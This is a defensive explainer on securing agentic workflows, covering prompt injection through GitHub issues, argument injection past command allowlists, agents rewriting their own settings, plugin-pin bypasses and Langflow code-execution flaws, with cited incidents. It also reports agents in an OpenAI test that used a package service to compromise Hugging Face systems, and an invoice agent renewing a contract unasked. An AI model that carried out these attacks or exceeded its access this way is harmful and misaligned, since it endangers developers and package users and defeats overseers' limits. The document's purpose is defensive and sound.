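# Securing agentic workflows against compromise through custom code execution and delegated access

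## Why code execution and borrowed access are dangerous together

An agentic workflow is an automated sequence of steps, at least one of which calls an agent. An agent is a language model in a loop that chooses actions, has them carried out and reads the results. Software teams use these workflows to sort bug reports, repair code and prepare releases. The agent needs a way to run code or call tools, and it needs delegated access, which is authority to act on behalf of a person or organisation. That access usually comes as a credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of authority. The scope of a credential is the set of operations and resources it permits.

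Security engineers have long dealt with code execution and borrowed access as separate risks. Remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine, is serious anywhere, but the attacker gains much less if the machine holds no keys. A powerful key does little harm while only trusted code can use it. An agentic workflow puts the code and the key in the same place and lets outside text influence what runs.

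### An invented example

Suppose a small team maintains an open-source library in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request. Each new issue starts a workflow on a runner, the machine where an automation platform such as GitHub Actions runs workflows. The workflow calls an agent to triage the issue by labeling it, looking for duplicates, trying to reproduce the bug and writing a reply.

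The agent can run shell commands on the runner. It has a key for the language model's paid API and a repository token with write access, which lets it change code as well as apply labels. The runner's environment also contains a package-publishing key, which the team uses to upload new versions of the library to the public registry from which users install it. Triage doesn't need this key, but somebody set it up for a release job and never removed it.

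### One step of the agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most of the description also applies to the triage agent. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, first assembles a prompt. For the triage agent, the prompt would contain the team's instructions, a list of tools and the text of the new issue. The harness then sends the prompt to the model over the network with the model API key attached, so a credential is already in use before the model has chosen anything.

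The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. The request is only text, so nothing has run yet. Code runs when the harness reads the request and starts a process on the runner, which is the team's machine, with the rights of the harness's account. If the command contacts GitHub to change a file, the process uses the delegated access by presenting the repository token. The harness then adds the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a final answer.

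Codex sends the earlier conversation with each new query, so a sentence from a hostile issue can still be in the prompt many commands later. A sandbox limits the files, processes and network destinations available to running code, but Bolin notes that the one Codex describes to the model covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Other tools often come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to discover and call tools offered by programs called MCP servers. Codex does not sandbox these tools, which must enforce their own guardrails, so a team may wrongly believe that its whole agent is sandboxed.

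An execution path is any route, including the shell, by which an input, file or model output leads to running code. Teams also build bespoke execution paths for their own products or workflows, such as a hook that fires when an issue arrives, a plugin, a custom node in a workflow editor, or a loader that unpacks attachments. Some of these start code without any request from the model.

When an agent's shell holds a publishing key in an environment variable, nearly all the code the agent runs can read the key. A program started from a shell normally receives a copy of the shell's environment variables, so a test suite that the agent runs to reproduce a bug gets the key, and so does every library the suite loads. This is ambient authority, which any code in a process can use without naming or requesting it.

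### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong with such authority. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also made the compiler collect statistics in a file in the system directory where the compiler was kept, so they gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

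The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the user took advantage of that right by giving the compiler the file's name. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term that now covers any program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks it.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none of them adequate. Restricting the compiler to the user's own directory would not work, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking the billing file by name would mean changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources and could not keep them separate.

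His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may use the object it names. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it a separate ticket for the debugging output. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler.

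Hardy also observes that the compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence. The same applies to agents. The forgotten publishing key changes what every existing triage command can do, although nobody has edited the triage code.

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the standard reference for least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its task requires. Saltzer (1973) had described the principle two years earlier, in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, and credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Most of the violations Saltzer had found seemed to come from short-term programming convenience or a lack of other guidance, a description that also fits the leftover key.

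Least privilege would have protected the billing file, because the compiler needed to write only the statistics file but had permission to write anywhere in the directory. A user could still have named the statistics file as the destination, and the compiler would have had the right to overwrite it. Hardy warns of this problem for anyone who tries to manage without capabilities. Narrowing a deputy's authority limits the damage, but users can still misdirect whatever authority remains.

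### When the deputy reads before it acts

Tymshare's programmers fixed in advance what the compiler would do, and the user controlled only one file name. An agent, by contrast, chooses its next action after reading text, and in the triage workflow strangers write much of that text. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the agent's input so that the model treats it as an instruction.

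In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the established fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, input that a website should handle as data runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model cannot enforce this separation because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Harnesses can label the data in a prompt, and developers can train models to respect the labels. These measures make attacks harder but do not create a boundary between data and instructions. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

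If so, capabilities alone will not protect the agent either. They worked for the compiler because its programmers decided which capability to use for each output. When an agent holds two capabilities, the model chooses between them after reading untrusted text.

David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the triage agent could not hold the publishing key or change code. Taken strictly, the rule also prevents it from labeling issues, since a stranger cannot label issues in someone else's repository. A team that wants automatic labels therefore has to accept that an attacker may sometimes apply the wrong ones, which is probably tolerable.

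The model can hardly ignore all instructions in an issue, because a good bug report consists largely of instructions for reproducing the bug. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, argues more generally that agents are useful partly because they act on new information, such as the documentation of an unfamiliar service. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs. The researchers accept that better-defended models can substantially reduce successful attacks, but they object to designs in which the model is the only barrier.

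They also examine eleven real attacks on agents and find a breach of least privilege in six. They chose the attacks themselves and sorted them afterwards, so the count doesn't show how common such breaches are, but it does suggest that a principle from the 1970s still describes the failures well. Applying the principle to agents is harder than applying it to ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can state what access it needs, but a general-purpose agent gets its job in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and the job may change along the way. The triage agent is an easier case because it does much the same thing for every issue, so the team can write down the access it needs.

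### Theft, steering, and steering that ends in theft

An attacker can use an agent's credentials without involving the model. Suppose the team's attachment loader has a flaw that lets a malicious file run code. That code can read the publishing key from the runner's environment and send it to the attacker. A perfectly robust model would not prevent this, since it may never have read the file. Once the attacker has the key, they can use it for everything in its scope, from any machine the registry accepts, until it expires or someone revokes it.

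In steering, the attacker writes issue text that leads the agent to use its own repository token and ordinary tools to alter code or close other people's reports. The attacker never obtains a credential, and the software may contain no conventional bug. The attacker can do only what the tools and token permit while the agent runs, but the changes remain afterwards. David C measures the possible impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

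An attacker who steers an agent with shell access can use it to steal data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which text hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secrets, such as API keys, from a local file and send them out through a network command. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could reach unknown domains but had mistakenly exempted this one. Removing the exemption fixes the problem for that command, but a limit on network destinations, enforced outside the agent, would also cover similar commands.

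The invented triage workflow closely resembles one used by Cline, an open-source coding agent. Khan's *Clinejection* reports that on 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an AI agent with broad privileges to triage issues, and that until 9 February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited it to compromise Cline's releases. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that the triage workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published nightly releases, so an attacker could use the first workflow to tamper with the second and expose the publishing credentials.

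On 17 February someone used a still-valid publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, a program users had not asked for. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, records that Cline marked the release as deprecated, which warns users against installing it, and revoked the token the same day. It also records that Cline called OpenClaw non-malicious and found no evidence of exposed user data. The database qualifies its attribution of the theft to the triage agent with "reportedly", and SafeDep cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Whatever the method, the token still worked eight days after the end of the exposure that Khan describes. Researchers have begun to automate the search for such weaknesses, and *Comment and Control* (2026) presents a tool that analyses and tests workflows on GitHub Actions and on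 n8n, another automation platform.

The distinction matters most in an emergency. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Stopping the triage agent keeps an attacker from steering it, but a stolen key still works, and revoking that key does not halt a command already under way.

### What a valid credential proves

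An upload by the team and an upload by a thief with the team's key can look the same to the package registry. The registry can check that the key is genuine and that its scope includes uploading. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary separates authenticating, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorising, which is granting access. A valid credential is evidence that someone once granted its holder permission for this kind of operation, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted this particular operation as part of the current task.

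The gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what it was asked to do exists even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI imagines an agent that processes invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, each component permits the payment. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Similarly, the triage agent's repository token permits code changes, although its task never called for any.

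*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar incident in OpenAI's internal tests. Agents were given access to a shared service to fetch software packages. They used it to make arbitrary internet requests and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them. The package service was in the same position as the compiler because it had network access that the agents lacked and used it on their behalf.

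Since a credential cannot show what its owner intended, a team also has to ask how much harm the agent could do if it goes wrong. A component's blast radius is the harm it can still cause after it is compromised, given all enforced limits. A prompt instruction that forbids publishing is not an enforced limit. A limit on one action also does not undo another. In OpenAI's example of an agent that drafts replies to customers, human approval can stop a message but cannot reverse the agent's reading of confidential records. The triage agent's blast radius includes every machine that installs the library, even though its task covers only labels and replies.

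### The order of work

The first step is to list every execution path and every credential within reach, including those that nobody remembers setting up. The team can then trace how an outsider's text or file might reach each credential, and narrow the access. Removing the publishing key from the triage job has almost no drawback and protects the key better than any guard around it. The team can also reduce the repository token's scope.

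The team should isolate whatever access remains. It can confine code to a sandbox and move secrets into a credential broker, a separate service that holds secrets and uses them for an agent after checking the request. Some permitted actions will still have serious consequences, so an independent control should check each of those before it happens. The team should then test these defenses with hostile issues and files, because a boundary that seems sound in design can still have a gap like the one in Claude Code's approval list. It should also decide in advance who will stop the agent if there is a compromise, who will revoke which credential, and how they will find out what the agent or the attacker changed.

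## Listing the ways a coding agent can run code

The harness has to give the model a list of its tools, so a team can usually find that list in a few minutes. It takes longer to find everything else that can start a program, including settings files, project folders and extensions. What can start a program also differs between machines. A maintainer's laptop and a runner may load the same project, but only the laptop has a person to answer a prompt.

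### Where to look

A list of the ways a coding agent can run code should start with its declared tools. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by Trail of Bits in October 2025, describes how the security firm's auditors do this. If they have the source code, they begin with the commands the agent may run without approval and how the harness executes them. Otherwise, they ask the agent which tools it has, try to obtain its built-in instructions and read the public documentation. The agent can leave tools out, so its answer needs to be checked. For each tool, the list should include which program it starts and which parts of the command the model can fill in.

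The next place to check is the files that the harness reads when it starts. These may be in the project folder, the user's profile or a location that the organisation manages. The relevant settings are lists of pre-approved commands, hooks, environment variables and definitions of MCP servers. A server definition often contains a command that the harness runs to start the server.

Other programs on the machine read files too. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* points out that anyone who opens a folder in VS Code, a widely used code editor, implicitly trusts dozens of configuration files. Most only set preferences, but some can start a process. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* mentions that writing to VS Code's task file, allowlists or MCP settings can lead to running code.

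Finally, the list should include extensions, both the agent's plugins and the editor's. A single plugin may bring several scripts and servers with it, so the reviewer should look inside each extension and find out how it updates.

For every path, a team should record who controls the input, when the code runs, whose privileges it has and what currently limits it. Anyone who can write to the relevant file counts as controlling the input, and that may include the agent itself. The team can test its list by logging which processes start during some ordinary runs. Any unlisted process is a path the team missed, but the test won't find paths that those runs didn't trigger. Workflow servers with code nodes have further paths and need their own inventory.

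### Pre-approved commands

Approving every command is tedious, so most harnesses let the agent run commands on an allowlist without asking. The allowlist typically includes utilities for finding files, searching text and inspecting a project's history, all of which sound harmless.

An attacker can get around an allowlist of command names by using arguments, the words after a command's name that tell it what to do. Many ordinary utilities accept an argument that names another program to start. In argument injection, an attacker gets such an argument into an allowed command. The harness checks only the command's name, so it runs the command, and the utility then starts a program that isn't on the allowlist.

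Trail of Bits auditors got three popular agents to execute code from a single prompt without human approval. They could not name the agents because they were still coordinating disclosure with the makers. One agent's allowlist included a command for running unit tests, which had an option for choosing the program that runs them. The auditors chose a shell.

Another agent permitted fewer commands, and its harness also filtered out well-known dangerous options and asked for approval before creating a file. The auditors still found two permitted commands with unrestricted options. One could write chosen text to a file and the other could execute a file, so together they could run arbitrary code, which the harness was supposed to prevent.

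The remaining agent used a design that Trail of Bits calls a facade. The model fills in a field, such as a search phrase, instead of writing a command, and a handler written by the developers validates the input and builds the command. But this handler inserted the phrase without marking it as data, so the search utility could interpret it as an option. The auditors used this flaw to run a file that the agent had just created, while the model treated the phrase as text to search for.

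Many harnesses run commands without a shell, which stops an attacker from chaining a second command onto the first. This is worth doing, but it made no difference here because the utilities themselves accepted the injected options.

The auditors typed their prompts directly, but they report that the same prompts work when an attacker puts them in code comments, log output, a repository or the rule files that agents read. In the triage workflow, the attacker would put them in an issue. SC Media describes research by Novee Security in which instructions hidden in a GitHub issue led Claude Code to execute code on a GitHub Actions runner, potentially exposing tokens. The injected program starts when the agent makes the tool call and, like any command the agent runs, has the permissions of the harness's account.

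Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main defence, because it limits the program regardless of the arguments used to start it. If a team can't use a sandbox, the next best choice is a facade whose handler puts an argument separator before any value from the model. The separator, usually a double hyphen, marks everything after it as data. This fully fixes the vulnerability in the third agent for utilities that support the separator, but it doesn't protect the first two agents, where the model could supply the options itself.

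Trail of Bits considers an allowlist without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed", since common utilities have hundreds of options and a filter has to block every harmful combination. Teams that keep such an allowlist should make it very short and check it against GTFOBins and LOLBins, public catalogues of ways attackers can misuse legitimate programs. Three agents are too few to show how common the flaw is across the industry, but Trail of Bits believes it is common, and the reasoning about options applies to any harness that checks only command names.

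Pre-approving a test command has a simpler problem, which is that tests are code. An agent that can edit files and run tests without approval can write any code into a test and run it, and filtering the command's arguments won't prevent this.

### Project files that act as configuration

Claude Code lets a team share agent settings through a file in the project repository, so every developer who downloads the project gets the same hooks and tools. Anyone who can commit to the repository can therefore change what the agent does on a colleague's machine.

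In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point reported three flaws that followed from this design. In each case, a developer downloads a repository and starts Claude Code in it, and a trust dialog appears with a choice of whether to proceed.

In the first flaw, the repository's settings contained a hook that ran at the start of a session. The dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", and Claude Code did ask before running ordinary shell commands, so the researchers expected another prompt, but the hook ran as soon as they accepted the dialog. Nothing warned the user that accepting the dialog also approved commands someone else had put in the settings file.

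The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a command run without even that agreement. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) A repository could define an MCP server along with the command that starts it. Anthropic had by then added a dialog that warned about such commands, but Claude Code also had settings that approved MCP servers automatically, and the repository could supply those settings too. In the researchers' test, the command ran before the user had answered the trust dialog.

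CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key without running any code from the project. A repository's settings could change the network address to which Claude Code sends its model requests, so a hostile repository could direct them to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent several of these requests during startup, each containing the full API key, before the user had answered the dialog asking whether to trust the project, so declining did not protect the key.

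Code run through the first two flaws had the developer's own privileges. In some ways, the stolen API key gave wider access than control of one machine would, because keys in the same Anthropic workspace share access to its stored files. The service was meant to block downloads of uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu had Claude generate an identical copy, which they could download. They could also delete files and run up charges.

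Anthropic's fixes changed different things:

- For the hooks flaw, it improved the warning. A user who accepts the dialog still lets the hooks run, but with a better idea of the risk.
- For CVE-2025-59536, it made MCP servers wait for the user's approval even if the repository's settings say to approve them automatically.
- For CVE-2026-21852, it made Claude Code hold back all API requests until the user confirms trust.

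The Hacker News gives the fixed versions as 1.0.87, 1.0.111 and 2.0.65 respectively. Check Point's timeline puts the fixes in August, September and December 2025, but The Hacker News dates each one slightly later, so the version numbers are safer to check than the dates.

All three fixes depend on the user making a sensible decision at the dialog, and there is some dispute about how well the dialog helps them do so. Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports that versions from 2.1 onwards replaced the detailed warning with a general question about whether the user trusts the project. It says that one keypress then starts an MCP server that the repository has supplied and approved. This is consistent with Anthropic's fix, since the server does wait for the keypress, but the user may not know what the keypress permits.

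Adversa AI also says that Claude Code skips the trust dialog when it runs "headless", without a person at the keyboard, as it normally does on a runner. If so, whoever controls the files on the runner effectively decides whether the agent trusts them. A workflow that checks out only the team's reviewed branch relies on that review. If it checks out a stranger's proposed change, the stranger may be able to supply the agent's settings.

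Amazon Q's extension for VS Code had the same problem as Claude Code. Wiz found that it loaded MCP server definitions from the project folder and started the servers without consent, giving them access to the developer's cloud credentials. Reviewers should treat changes to these configuration files as changes to code, and the inventory should list the files even if they contain nothing dangerous now.

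### Agents that can edit their own settings

The Check Point flaws required someone to put malicious settings in a repository. If the agent can write to its own settings file, an attacker only needs to get the agent to read some text.

*Amp Code*, by security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes such a case in Amp, a coding agent then built by Sourcegraph. Amp kept its allowlist and MCP server definitions in the user's VS Code settings file, and it could write files outside the project folder without asking the developer. Rehberger hid instructions in a code comment, and when Amp read the comment, it edited its own settings.

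Two kinds of edit led to code execution. Amp could add a command to its allowlist, and its shell tool would then run that command without approval. The tool's approval rule worked as designed, but Amp could edit the list that the rule depended on. Amp could also define a new MCP server, which it started immediately. In both cases, the new code ran with the developer's privileges.

Rehberger reported the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* dates the public disclosure to 5 August. The disclosure does not include details of what Sourcegraph changed. Verdent, another vendor, says in a later guide that Amp now requires approval for MCP servers defined in a project but not for those in the user's global settings. That rule alone would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, which altered the user's settings. Someone assessing Amp today should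 therefore test whether the agent can still write to the settings file without consent.

Moving settings out of the project is still good advice for most agents, because many can write only inside the project folder. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* recommended this for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had a similar flaw, and also recommended that Kiro not write files without approval. Amp shows why both measures matter, since moving a settings file to the user's profile protects it only if the agent cannot write there.

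Amazon reported in August 2025 that it had fixed the Kiro flaw in version 0.1.42. Almost a year later, Fishbein (2026), working with Eran Segal, found that hidden instructions on a web page could again make Kiro rewrite its MCP configuration and run code on the developer's machine. A fixed settings flaw can return, so a team should repeat the test after updates.

A rule that protects only the agent's own settings file also leaves gaps. Many developers use two agents on one project, and Embrace The Red shows that one compromised agent can rewrite the other's configuration to give it more capabilities. Symbolic links, file entries that point to another location, create another gap. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*, Wiz found that a link in a hostile repository could lead six agents to write outside the project, so an edit to an apparently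 harmless file could change a settings file elsewhere.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the link problem in their products. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Claude Code 2.1.173 and later nevertheless work out where a link leads. The fix that covers all these cases is to find the real destination of every write and refuse the write if the destination file can change what any agent may run. Only the developer, acting outside the agent, should be able to lift the refusal.

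### Plugins and the promise of a pin

Plugins add skills, commands, hooks and MCP servers to an agent. Red Hat (2026) describes a chain in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script may contact an MCP server. The user agreed to the installation but never saw these later steps, which all run with the user's full permissions. Unless someone has pinned the plugin's version, reinstalling it fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment.

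The usual way to guard against changes to a plugin after review is to pin it to the reviewed version. Most plugins come from repositories managed with Git, which stores each version of a project as a commit. Each commit has a 40-character hash that identifies one exact snapshot of the files. A marketplace can review a snapshot and put its hash in the catalogue. The agent is then supposed to install only that snapshot, even if the plugin's owner later changes the repository.

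On 17 September 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR (also called Air Security) published a flaw that defeats this promise. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the right commit but never verified that they had received it. Git allows a branch, which is a movable line of development, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git may then select the branch. The agent installs the code on that branch but reports that it has installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a different version of the same mistake.

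The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, either as its original author or by taking it over, but doesn't need to compromise the marketplace or persuade the user to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* quotes AIR's explanation that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the flawed step. When the marketplace moves its pin to a newer commit, the attacker's code can reach people who installed the plugin long ago, and it runs with their privileges.

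AIR says its earlier research found 925 skills whose repositories had been open to such a takeover in practice, with 134,000 agents using them. These are AIR's own counts, and AIR sells a marketplace that it describes as unaffected by Plugin4Shell. The technical finding is better supported, because OpenAI's public changelog for Codex includes a new check of exactly this kind.

To fix this, the agent only needs to check which commit it actually fetched and stop if that differs from the pin. AIR points out that this check has to happen inside the agent, so a marketplace cannot provide it. The check restores only the original guarantee that the fetched plugin matches the pinned commit. A reviewer can still approve a malicious commit, and an approved plugin can still download more code when it runs.

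Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September and published the following results on 6 October in *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status for users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in 2.1.179, though the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the installed commit, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
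| GitHub Copilot | GitHub replied that its own platform blocks branch names that imitate hashes | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it is retiring the product and will not patch it | Permanently exposed; Google directs users to Antigravity |

GitHub correctly replied, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, that a plugin hosted on GitHub cannot use the branch trick. But Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, and Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow the branch names the trick relies on. Until Copilot has a fix, its users can reduce the risk by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub. That restriction does not protect Gemini CLI. Help Net Security notes that Antigravity avoids the flaw because it has no such pinning system, so users who switch to it still lack a working pin.

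As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory, according to reporting that Digital Matters cites. A team that relies on security bulletins or scanners could easily miss it. The inventory should therefore record the agent's version as well as the plugin's. Claude Code 2.1.179 includes this fix and the three fixes for the Check Point flaws.

### The triage agent's inventory

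Suppose the open-source team now lists the ways code can run on its triage runner. It already knew about the shell, the tests and the attachment loader. It also finds a labelling plugin hosted on a Git server outside GitHub, and a settings file on the main branch that defines a startup hook and an MCP server for searching old issues. The workflow checks out only the main branch, and the platform discards the runner after each job.

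Everything in the table runs under the runner's account and can read the credentials in its environment, including the forgotten publishing key.

| Execution path | Who controls the input | When code runs | What the team should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Anyone who opens an issue, by steering the model | When the harness accepts the model's request | Replace the general shell with a few narrow tools, and confine what remains |
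| Issue search on the MCP server | Anyone who opens an issue, through the search phrase | When the model calls the tool | Put an argument separator before the phrase and avoid the shell |
| Test suite and its libraries | Contributors, library maintainers, and anyone whose reproduction code the agent saves | When the agent runs the tests | Treat each test run as untrusted code |
| Startup hook and MCP definition in the project settings | Anyone who can change the main branch, including the agent through its token | When the harness starts, before the model reads the issue | Require human review of every change to these files |
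| Agent settings in the runner's user profile | The agent and any program it starts | When the harness next reads the file, possibly during the same job | Make the file read-only for the agent's account |
| Labelling plugin | The owner of the plugin's repository | When the harness installs or loads the plugin | Use an agent version that verifies the pin, or remove the plugin |
| Attachment loader | Anyone who attaches a file to an issue | When the issue arrives, whether or not the model reads the file | Stop unpacking attachments automatically, or repair and confine the loader |

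Discarding the runner after each job erases any changes an attacker made to settings in the user profile. Changes to the project settings can persist because they can be committed to the repository. The agent's repository token permits code changes, so unless the main branch requires human review, an attacker could use a hostile issue to get the agent to commit a new hook. That hook would run at the start of every later triage job. It could also run on the maintainers' laptops the next time they update their copies of the project and start the same agent, in folders they trusted long ago.

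## Listing the ways workflow servers and data pipelines run code

A workflow server stays on and answers requests from the network, sometimes from anyone on the internet, whereas a coding agent runs when a developer or an automated job starts it. An inventory of the ways the server runs code therefore has to cover the requests it accepts as well as the files it reads. Many of these servers are visual workflow builders, in which users draw an agentic workflow as boxes joined by lines. The finished drawing is called a flow, and each box is a node that does one job, such as querying a model, searching a database or running a script.

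Langflow, an open-source builder that IBM now owns, is well documented because attackers targeted it so heavily in 2026. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity at VulnCheck, a company that tracks the exploitation of software flaws, lists twelve Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited by mid-August. Before 2026, there was evidence that attackers had exploited only one.

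### Why builders run users' code and hold their keys

No builder can come with a node for every service and file format, so builders often let users write their own. Custom nodes in Langflow are written in Python, and Indusface's *CVE-2026-0768* explains that Langflow deliberately lets users put arbitrary code in them. Langflow's *Security* page calls the product a code execution platform and warns that users' Python has full access to the server process, its files and its network. Langflow does not isolate users who share a process, and the same page describes its access controls as "designed for usability, not security enforcement". A company that gives fifty employees accounts on one Langflow server should assume that any of them can read what the others have stored there.

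These servers store mostly credentials. A flow that looks up a customer, asks a model to draft a letter and saves the result to cloud storage needs a key for each of those services. The server keeps the keys so that the flow can run when its author is away. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig, lists keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, along with database connections, as typical contents of a Langflow server. Some of these are in environment variables and others in Langflow's database, and code in any node can read both. This is the triage runner's ambient authority on a larger scale, because a workflow server accumulates keys from every flow built on it, while the runner holds the keys for one repository and disappears after each job.

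These servers are also easy to reach. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that teams spent 2025 setting up Langflow, Flowise, n8n, Dify and similar tools to try out ideas. He said many ended up on public addresses because somebody wanted to show a colleague a flow, and nobody took responsibility for patching them. He added that Langflow ships with its login disabled. Censys, which scans the internet, counted about 7,000 exposed Langflow servers, according to The Stack. Not every exposed server is vulnerable, so VulnCheck's data, which showed hundreds of vulnerable hosts, is a better guide to how many an attacker could have taken over.

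Turning on Langflow's login may not have kept attackers out. IBM disclosed that versions up to 1.10.1 had a built-in superuser password, which the server applied at startup even if the operator had configured a different one.

### What to look for

The team should first find the servers, including the ones people set up for a demonstration and forgot. It should then list each server's code nodes, including nodes with a visible code editor, nodes that pass text to an interpreter, and nodes in which a model writes the code. Imported flows need the same check, since attackers can hijack the templates that people share for builders such as n8n.

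An endpoint is an address at which a server accepts one kind of request. Validation endpoints deserve particular attention because some of them run the code that their names suggest they only check. For public flows, which outsiders can use without an account, a reviewer needs to establish what a visitor can send besides the flow's normal input. If the builder is open source, the reviewer can search for the places where it evaluates text as code and trace them back to the endpoints that reach them. Testing those endpoints from outside the company's network, without an account, then shows which ones accept requests from outsiders.

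File handling is easy to overlook as a way to run code. One Langflow endpoint didn't check the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could write a file anywhere on the server (CVE-2026-5027). In May 2026, an attacker used this flaw on one of VulnCheck's decoys, which are real but deliberately vulnerable servers, and installed a program for collecting credentials over the next two weeks. Loading a cache can also run code, since some formats for saved data can carry instructions that run when a program loads them. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow Disk Cache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes such a case. The list should also cover MCP server settings, which IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) includes among the ways an attacker could run commands on a Langflow server.

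Langflow has a beta setting that turns off custom code, which is on by default. The current edition of Langflow's *Block custom components* states that the setting also stops built-in nodes that execute code. The version 1.9 edition mentions only custom nodes and code editing, so the protection depends on the version. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-9135* describes a flaw in this protection. Langflow checked a node's main code field but missed Python stored in the node's other fields. An attacker needed an account that could create flows, but the setting should restrain users with such accounts.

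### A public endpoint that accepted code

CVE-2026-33017 came from a Langflow feature that lets the owner of a flow, such as a chatbot, make it public so that visitors can use it without an account. When a visitor opens a public flow, the server first builds it by fetching its description from the database and creating each node, which executes the Python in the node's definition.

The endpoint for building public flows also accepted an optional flow description. If a caller supplied one, the server built that flow instead of the stored one. According to *CVE-2026-33017* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the server ran the caller's code with no sandbox. Accepting a flow description would make sense in the editor, where a logged-in user may want to test changes before saving them, but a visitor to someone else's chatbot has no reason to supply one.

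According to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a public database's copy of the Langflow advisory, an attacker needed a server with a public flow and that flow's identifier, which appears in the link that the owner shares. Under the default login settings, an attacker could also obtain a superuser token and create a public flow. The server then built the attacker's flow under the owner's identity and with the server's privileges. This flaw resembles the one in Hardy's compiler, which used its own permission on a file that the user had named.

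Langflow fixed an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login for its validation endpoint. That fix would not have worked here because the public endpoint is meant for people without accounts. The advisory instead recommended deleting the optional field, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-33017* reproduces the patch that did so. Visitors can still send any input to a public flow, but the server loads the flow itself from the database.

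### The advisory, the attacks and the missing release

GitHub published the advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers within hours and recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after publication. Over 48 hours, it saw attempts from six internet addresses. Four sent identical code, so Sysdig thinks a single operator probably ran them. Later attackers went further, reading environment variables and searching for files that hold secrets.

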